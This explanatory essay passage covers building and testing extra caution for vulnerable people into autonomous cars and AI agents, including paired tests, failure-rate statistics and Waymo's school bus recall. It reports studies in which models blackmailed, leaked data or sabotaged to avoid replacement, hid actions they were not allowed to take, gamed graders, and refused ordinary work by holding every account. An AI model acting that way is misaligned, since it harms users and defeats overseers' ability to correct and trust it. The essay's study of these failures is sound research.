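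Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios alongside a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The risks to the car were about the same under both planners, but the risks to other people were much lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. In the accidents that happened in the simulations, however, the two planners caused similar amounts of harm to people outside the car, which the researchers attribute to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

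#### Newer work on the same problem

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A driver with a car in the blind spot can't predict what it will do, even if the car has a perfect view of the driver. They built a planner that also estimates how well other people can predict the car, and tested it in 683 scenarios. When the planner balanced the car's risk against other people's, the car's risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than when it considered only the car, and the risk to each other road user was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. A version that considered only other people did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car itself.

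In one merging scenario, the balanced planner also took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its behavior well, and slowed down to wait for a larger gap when they couldn't. This planner could take extra care around children without giving them special weight, since a child is often bad at judging what a car will do next. But the scenarios were junctions, merges and highways, the other road users never reacted to the car, and the researchers set those road users' uncertainty by hand, so the percentages may be quite different near a school.

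#### What the formulas leave out

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left personal characteristics, including age and frailty, out of their harm estimate, in line with what ethics committees have asked for. The speed formula can't compensate for this omission, because an 80 kg adult hit by the same car has almost the same change of speed as the child, 16.3 mph.

There is good reason not to let a car decide that one person's life is worth more than another's. A planner can account for age without making that decision, because age affects both the probability and the severity of harm, which are both factors in the Hand formula. A planner that ignores age underestimates the danger to the people who most need it to slow down. Li and Okhrin also treat all road users equally in their risk limit, though they note that a developer could give pedestrians and cyclists extra weight.

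The responsibility principle is harder to defend near a school. It gives a pedestrian who breaks the traffic rules less weight in the planner's average, though never zero. The girl in Santa Monica crossed outside a crosswalk, so the principle could have given her less protection than an adult who waited for the signal. But courts expect drivers to allow for children's mistakes. The simulations didn't test the responsibility principle.

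The most serious omission is anyone the car hasn't detected. Geisslinger and colleagues add up the risks to detected road users, so the girl would have added nothing to the total until she came out from behind the queue. Li and Okhrin assume that the car's perception is reliable and tell the planner about at most four pedestrians and cyclists, though there may be many more at school drop-off time. To slow down early, a planner of this kind would need to allow for people who might be hidden from view, as the RSS rule for limited visibility does.

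### Counting side effects on other people

Software agents also affect people who are not part of their task. Engineers call these unintended consequences side effects, and have tried to discourage them by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, base the penalty on how the agent's actions affect others. Their agent multiplies other people's expected future rewards by a "caring coefficient" and adds the result to its own reward. If the coefficient is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

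In one experiment, two simulated workers each have to build a box, and both need the only key to the workshop. If the first worker, the one being trained, leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second worker, who can't finish, scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first worker's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so a caring coefficient just over 1/90, or about 0.011, is enough to make the first worker return it. With a coefficient above 1, the first worker waits and lets the second go first. Their scores then swap, from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25, and the total doesn't improve.

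The result is encouraging for anyone who wants modest extra care from an agent. An agent needs to care only slightly about a person to make a small effort, such as holding a disconnection for a ventilator user, when that effort prevents a large harm.

Too much care for one person can burden somebody else. In another example, three simulated people want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it also puts up a fence, which loses it 50 points and forces the third person to take the long way too. The agent switches to the fence at a coefficient a little above 2.5, where the owner's weighted loss from the third person walking through the garden exceeds the combined loss from the fence and the detour.

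The formula also has a version that counts only harm, so the agent gains nothing by improving anyone's position. This is closer to what most people would mean by extra caution. For example, an energy supplier wants its agent to avoid causing a customer's death, but doesn't want it to pay customers' bills.

Other penalties are based on the agent's own abilities. One of them, attainable utility preservation, discourages actions that would change how well the agent could pursue other goals later. This can stop a robot from breaking a vase while crossing a room. It would be little help to the person on the ventilator, because the agent can switch the meter back on at any time and has lost none of its own abilities.

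*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which tested this penalty, warns that it can make an agent worse at its main task and tempt developers to cut corners on safety to stay competitive. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising for some types of side effect but thought important problems remained. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how an agent would learn what real people value, a gap that matters a great deal here. They also note that their agent might avoid finishing a task, because effects on others are counted only at the end. An agent that held every disconnection indefinitely would be an example.

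### Teaching a language model to take care

Developers of language models can shape an agent's behaviour in three main ways. They can train it on documents that discuss the principles it should follow, so that it learns them roughly as it learned everything else it has read. They can train it to imitate demonstrations, which are sample conversations or tasks in which an AI behaves well. Or they can let it attempt tasks, have people or another model grade the results, and use reinforcement learning to make highly graded behaviour more common.

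A demonstration shows what to do but often leaves the reason unclear. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that explanations given beforehand can change what a model learns from the same demonstrations. They trained two copies of a small model on conversations in which an AI preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before this training, one copy had read documents attributing these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents attributing them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

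They then used the method on a more serious problem. In the tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. One model behaved badly in 68% of tests at first, and in 5% after it studied the principles and then saw demonstrations. For a second model, the rate fell from 54% to 7%. Training on demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

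Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the principles. All versions had the same five rules, but one added the reasons for each rule and another added more detailed rules, about as long in total as the reasons. Both additions made the models behave better. The reasons were more effective at stopping models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify doing harm. In one model, the rate of this fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules. A supplier's agent could misuse a rule in this way by deciding that cutting off a customer who doesn't pay protects customers in general.

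### How far the training carries over

No developer can demonstrate every situation in which somebody might get hurt, so training an agent to take extra care is only useful if the agent also does so in new situations. Anthropic has some of the best evidence that this can happen and some of the best reasons to doubt it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. Training a model first on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced the bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1%.

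Next they trained the model on conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI has no tools in these conversations and isn't facing the dilemma itself. This training worked as well as the best of the earlier training but used about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated audit, whereas direct training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits.

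This suggests that a bank's agent may learn less from a thousand examples of held payments than from a smaller set of conversations about why a confused customer deserves patience. Nobody has shown this for vulnerable people, however. Blackmail is also easier to train against because an agent should never do it. A bank's agent should hold some payments but not all, so its training has to teach it how much caution each case warrants as well as the principle behind that caution.

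Two further results matter for agents that businesses build on someone else's model. Nearly all of Claude 4's training on avoiding harm took place in ordinary chats, without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely explains the bad behaviour. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats and varying the instructions helped, even though the model never needed the tools. The model also behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. An energy supplier that renames its agent might therefore get a little less of the character that the developer trained.

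Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful view from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

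The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to the tests they had, but they say they can't rule out failures those tests would miss. Lindsey was writing about what happened after models were used much more widely. A developer should probably expect training on principles to help, but shouldn't assume it has worked in a situation nobody has checked.

Some newer evidence is also hopeful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to a test the agents hadn't used, to long conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and to larger models. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, Chen and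 colleagues chose these problems partly because they already had public tests to train against.

### Four ways the caution can go wrong

#### It spreads to everyone

If training penalizes harm but not delay, the agent's safest policy is to hold everything. This happens in the weighted example at a weight of 10. A language model can also learn to hold everything if its demonstrations include many cases involving ventilators and hardly any ordinary overdue accounts.

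The usual remedy is to reward the agent for finishing tasks and to train it on matched pairs of examples, in which it holds the step for one household and goes ahead for another that differs only in the medical note. Evidence that this works is mostly indirect. De Groot and colleagues' planner was both safer and faster than the standard one, and the AI-designed training in Chen and colleagues' study largely preserved the models' general abilities. But a model can keep its general abilities and still bother every customer, so a developer has to measure needless holds separately.

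#### A keyword sets it off

An agent trained on notes that say "ventilator" may learn to respond to the word rather than the danger. It would then hold the account of a customer who complained about a broken bathroom ventilator but, like the medical-flag rule, miss the note about a "breathing machine". ChatGPT for Teens may have had a similar problem when it offered needless crisis resources in response to questions about ADHD.

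Developers can vary the wording, include harmless notes that contain the alarming words, and explain in the training documents that the danger comes from losing power. The cheese experiment supports including the explanation, since models trained on identical examples learned different things depending on the explanation they were given. Kutasov and colleagues' success with more varied training environments supports varying the wording. Neither experiment tested keywords directly.

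#### It is for the grader's benefit

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior gets a good grade. If graders like responses that mention vulnerable customers, an agent may learn to write a concerned paragraph about a customer's ventilator and then send the disconnection order anyway. It may also learn to be careful only when a situation looks like a test.

Better principles may not fix this. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its grading, and they think developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the principles. They also got worse results when they selected training examples with the model that normally scores Claude's responses than when they used a judge instructed to look for the specific bad behaviour.

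One remedy is to grade outcomes, such as whether the power stayed on in a simulated house, and ignore how caring the agent sounded. Another is to keep some tests out of training, because a model trained on a test can pass it without having improved in general. Lindsey's team is working on a third, looking for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. He reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written explanations may become less informative. No one has yet shown that any of these remedies makes an agent's care for vulnerable people genuine.

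#### It copies careless people

A car that learns from recordings of human drivers will learn their habits near schools, including the bad ones. The driver in *Jackson v Murray* didn't slow down for a stopped school minibus, but a recording of that drive would have looked normal if the girl had stayed behind the minibus. Most careless driving ends without a crash, so developers can't remove it from their data just by deleting the crashes.

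Training only on the slow drives doesn't fully solve the problem either. Many drivers outside a school at half past eight are going slowly because of the car in front. Software that copies them may learn to slow down for traffic rather than for children, and then speed up when the road is clear, even if a child is standing behind a parked van.

Instead of collecting demonstrations, developers can write better ones. One example is the hand-written expert driver that slows down before hidden areas, which doesn't depend on how people actually drive. Kutasov and colleagues have the clearest evidence that improving demonstrations is worth the effort, though they studied conversations rather than driving. In their advice training, Claude drafted each response, reviewed it against the relevant part of its constitution, and rewrote it. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model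 misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%.

Someone still has to decide what the better demonstration looks like. A written set of principles is a reasonable guide for advice about a dilemma. But the developer has to choose how fast a car should go beside a school queue, and neither the recordings nor the principles specify the right speed.

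## Testing whether the extra care is real

Once a developer has chosen how much slower a car should go beside a school queue, someone has to check that it does. A compliance test can't do this, because it only checks whether an agent broke a rule, and no specific rule requires the extra caution. In a 25 mph zone, a car passes at 25 mph or at 17. The energy supplier's agent passes whether it holds or sends the order to disconnect the ventilator household, because the supplier's policy permits both.

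An agent that behaves carefully near vulnerable people may be doing so for some other reason. The Waymo in Santa Monica may have been going 17 mph because of the school, or only because it had just turned a corner. To tell which, a tester has to see what the agent does when nobody vulnerable is there.

### Two versions of one case

In a paired test, the agent faces two cases that differ only in whether a vulnerable person is present, and the rules permit the action in both. For the supplier's agent, both cases could have the same debt, the same two notices and the same policy. One account has a note about a home ventilator. The other has a note of about the same length saying the customer prefers email, so the agent can't score well just by holding every account that has a note.

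Two measures matter. The rise in precaution is how much more often the agent takes the precaution when a vulnerable person is present. The needless rate is how often it takes the precaution when nobody needs it. Suppose a supplier tries four agents on 100 pairs each:

| Agent | Holds with a ventilator | Holds without one (needless rate) | Rise in precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
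| B | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| C | 88% | 4% | 84 points |
| D | 45% | 1% | 44 points |

All four agents would pass a compliance test. A test that used only ventilator households would rank B first, although B holds almost everything. The rise alone can also mislead. An agent that held every ventilator account and half of the others would have a rise of 50 points, better than D's, while delaying half of the supplier's ordinary work.

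C protects more households than D but also holds more accounts needlessly. The second difference matters more than it seems to because ordinary accounts are far more common. If one overdue account in 300 belongs to a household with a ventilator, then 30,000 overdue accounts include 100 ventilator households and 29,900 others. C protects 43 more of the ventilator households than D does and needlessly holds 897 more of the other accounts. If each needless hold costs £10 in electricity and staff time, the supplier pays about £210 for each additional household that C protects. That is clearly worth paying when someone might otherwise die, but it might not be if the precaution prevented only a late fee.

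Chance affects these figures too. Let b be the number of pairs in which the agent takes the precaution only for the vulnerable person, c the number in which it does so only for the other person, and n the total number of pairs. The rise and its approximate margin of error at 95% confidence are

rise = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If C held only the ventilator account in 85 pairs and only the other account in one, its rise is 84 points, give or take about 8. That is strong evidence that C is better than D, but not that C is better than an agent with a rise of 80.

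#### Pairs for a car

A car's caution is a matter of degree, so a tester would compare speeds. The paired scenarios also need a different design. If the only difference between them is a child hidden behind a parked van, even a very careful car will drive both identically until the child appears, as the hand-written expert driver does. A careless car will too, so the measured rise in caution is zero for both.

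The tester should vary what a driver could notice. One version of the test could have a queue of cars outside a school at half past eight, and the other could have the same queue outside a car wash. A car that passes the school queue at 12 mph and the car wash queue at 20 is responding to the school. A car that passes both at 12 may just be slowing down for queues, which is safe enough beside a school but delays traffic needlessly elsewhere.

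An agent can also become less cautious when a person is described as vulnerable. Yoldas and colleagues in effect ran a paired test when they added one detail to descriptions of pedestrians, and all four of their models stopped less often for people described as paralysed. A tester who looked only for extra caution could easily have missed that.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the developer improves agent C until it holds the account in 300 ventilator cases out of 300. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If an agent fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

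(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. One failure in those 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the supplier's agent handles 2,000 ventilator households a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 disconnections.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A software agent can feasibly be run through that many in a simulation, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble the cases the agent will meet. The supplier would learn a lot about one ventilator note by testing 30,000 rewordings of it, but very little about how the agent would treat a customer whose daughter writes that "Dad can't be without the machine". Real accounts picked at random would have realistic notes, but at one ventilator in 300 accounts,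 a sample of 30,000 would contain only about 100 households with one. Even if the agent handled all 100 correctly, its failure rate for such households could plausibly be as high as 3%.

Cars can't build up evidence this quickly on real roads. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the American road death rate at roughly one per 74 million miles. By the same shortcut, a fleet would have to drive about 220 million miles without a death for us to be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. They also point out that companies keep changing the software, so it isn't clear that miles driven on an old version count as evidence about the new one.

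### Tests that change the user

Researchers have varied people's vulnerability in tests of advice. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) based 48 questions about health and personal finance on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no information about who was asking. Professionals in the two fields also invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

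OpenAI's o3 model then scored every answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The answers scored about 5, which counts as safe, for a generic user and 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. Scores for clients with medium vulnerability were in between. Health advice lost about a point, and financial advice hardly changed.

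The advice was worded identically, so the only change was in what the judge knew about who would follow it. A tester who doesn't specify who is asking therefore tests safety for a fairly typical person.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues gave the models some of this information too, adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. With more facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about a point remained between the scores with and without the full profile. The models apparently adjusted their advice a little, though not enough. Users' choice of facts doesn't seem to be the problem. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of the five facts that users said they would be most likely to mention were also in the professionals' top five. For financial questions, the average was 3.75.

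No human experts checked the scores, and the model that judged the advice may have marked it down partly because a profile of an isolated person in debt sounds alarming. Kempermann and colleagues find some reassurance in the similar pattern across all three models and both subjects, but the same judge scored everything, so any bias it had would also have been consistent. The study is good evidence that testers need to specify the user, but weaker evidence of how unsafe the advice was.

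The benchmark *U-SafeBench*, from *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), also tests whether an answer is safe for a specific user. *PSG-Agent* (2025) extends this to agents by keeping the request the same and changing the user's profile, in eight types of scenario that include medical and financial ones. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) examines how personal information can also make an agent less careful, because an agent that remembers harmless things about a user may treat a harmful request as legitimate.

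These benchmarks vary the user, but the ventilator household is a third party. A test of care toward that household would have to keep the supplier's instruction the same and vary who lives in the home. It should also measure what the agent does, such as whether it sends or holds a disconnection, because the household never sees the agent's advice.

### Good answers and good conduct

A model may explain very well why nobody should cut off a ventilator and still do it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that telling a model its target was a real person did not reduce its harmful acts, even though the same model often described those acts as harmful when asked separately. A supplier that only asked its agent questions about vulnerable customers would learn little about what the agent does when working through 300 accounts overnight.

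An agent can also act well once and badly the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models questions that are easy for people. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to succeed on repeated tries and on slightly different versions of each question. The exam wasn't about vulnerable people, but the same gap would be serious for someone whose account an agent reviews every month. If the agent has a 97% chance of holding a ventilator household's account each time, independently, its chance of holding it 12 times in a row is 0.97¹², or 69%. Nearly a third of these households would have their power cut off at least once in a year.

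Testers should therefore repeat each pair many times and report both the agent's average score and how often it gets every repeat right.

Businesses also increasingly divide work among several agents, and a team may be less careful than any of its members. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied this on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less than an agent working alone and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it to another agent. Making one agent the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator write down what safety required. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

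At the supplier, one agent might summarise the account notes, another confirm that the household had two notices, and a third send the orders. The first could leave out the ventilator because its summary is about payment history, and the third could assume that somebody has already checked for medical problems. Each agent might pass a paired test on its own, so the supplier needs to test all three together, from the original note to the meter.

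### Checking Waymo's school bus fix

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that it can be hard to confirm a fix has worked, even when the violation is easy to recognise. Passing a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal in every US state, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), so a compliance test was appropriate.

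In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the fault came from a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The first case Waymo knows of happened on 22 September.

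That same month in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo went around a stopped school bus, passing its stop arm and coming close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Atlanta's public schools eventually counted six such incidents.

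Austin had more recorded cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, though the higher count may reflect its cameras. The school district had put them on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo installed a software fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. It told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, but the district found five more violations after that. Some of the cars involved may not have received the fix yet.

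On 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop running from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped running during those hours or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). The district says Waymo refused. On 1 December, when every car supposedly had the fix, Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year.

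#### A parking lot and a recall

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of testing, and Waymo brought two cars. According to the district's transport director, two or three more violations followed the test. The test may have been useful for collecting data on different buses' lights, but seven buses in a parking lot are a very small sample of the conditions a car meets on the street, which include traffic, glare and hills that block the view.

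Waymo filed its recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 cars that already had the remedy, the November update, so it put the fix on record without changing the cars. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the NTSB found that the car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

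The January incident seems to have had a different cause from the one Waymo described in its recall. The car had stopped and sent a question to a human, as many people would want a cautious agent to do, but the human answered incorrectly. The car might have passed a test of its software alone.

There may have been other causes too. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall's explanation doesn't match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed. The district's transport director also said that some cars didn't stop before reaching the bus. If they were right, Waymo could have fully fixed the fault it described and still had cars passing buses.

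#### The new query and Waymo's reply

By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations. NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 and announced it three days later. According to Claims Journal, the query covers 2,895 cars and will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA's total is confidential, but at least 14 of Austin's 24 violations came before Waymo began installing the fix, so NHTSA has probably counted incidents from other places or later dates.

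Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is compatible with NHTSA's account, because the later incidents may have happened between November and March. The query is also not a finding that the fix failed.

But a lack of citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a car usually gets a citation only if the bus has a camera or a police officer is nearby. The strength of the evidence depends on how many stopped school buses the cars have met since March. If they met 3,000 and passed none, the true rate of passing could still be one in 1,000. If they met 300 and passed none, it could be one in 100, which would mean a lot of buses for a fleet of nearly 3,000 cars.

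The rule comes with flashing lights, cameras and $300 tickets, but after a year it is still unclear whether the problem is over. Checking whether a car slows enough beside a school queue would be much harder, because no one issues citations when a car is less careful than it should be.

The district asked Waymo to stop running at bus times while the company sorted out its compliance. No law required this, so it was a request for extra caution. According to the district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes, Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

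### What averages can hide

Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company also believed its November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

Koopman thinks the overall figure is irrelevant. He would apply the careful and competent standard to each situation separately, and keep robotaxis out of any where they don't meet it. In a rough comparison of school bus violations, he counts 24 for Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, and estimates around 1% for human drivers. This is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi may be on the road all day and meet far more buses than a private car. A rate per bus encountered would be better. His other figure is more informative.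 About 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester didn't receive a second, while Waymo's cars, which share the same software, kept getting them.

Koopman and Widen worry about shifted risk and give an extreme example in which automated cars halve road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. They don't expect this to happen, but doubt the public would accept such a trade. They also warn that a new robotaxi on city streets can easily look safe compared with the average driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives on snowy country roads.

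Less extreme numbers show what the disagreement is about. Suppose a city would have the following injuries in a year, depending on who did the driving:

| People injured | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Children at school buses | 2 | 6 |
| Other pedestrians | 40 | 10 |
| People in vehicles | 158 | 84 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

In this invented example, robotaxis halve total injuries but injure three times as many children at school buses. No child is known to have been hurt in Waymo's school bus incidents.

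#### The case for averages

Someone who favours averages can point out that removing the robotaxis would spare four children but injure 104 other people, some of them also children. These people are harder to picture than a child beside a bus, but they would be hurt just as badly. In a 2017 report that Koopman and Widen discuss, Kalra and Groves argued on similar grounds for deploying automated cars once they are modestly safer than human drivers, because waiting for near-perfect ones leads to more deaths in the meantime.

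The same reasoning applies to the Austin district's request. The hours it listed come to about eight a day, or roughly a sixth of the year if schools open for 180 days. If human drivers took over a sixth of the robotaxis' work in the invented city, about 17 more people would be injured to spare at most four children. Fewer than 17 would be injured if many of the trips didn't happen, or if the robotaxis were often empty, as the one in January was.

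Averages are also harder to manipulate. A critic who divides road users into enough groups will find one that seems to do worse. If robotaxis were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 separate groups, and a critic tested each group at the usual 5% level, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one appeared to be at greater risk. Smaller groups also take longer to provide enough data. A fleet's operator can have solid evidence about pedestrians in general years before it has any about children at bus stops.

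These are good reasons to prefer the robotaxis to human drivers if those are the only options, but a company usually has others. Koopman suggests that Waymo could route its cars around scheduled bus stops, which school districts publish with estimated times, or put human safety drivers in cars near school buses. If avoiding the stops cut the robotaxis' work in the invented city by only 1%, it would lead to about one extra injury elsewhere and could spare up to four children. A narrow precaution like this can therefore improve the average too, so a good overall record isn't a reason to reject it.

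Naming the groups before looking at the results is a fairly simple way to avoid finding a bad group by chance. Children at school buses would be an obvious choice, since every state already has a law to protect them.
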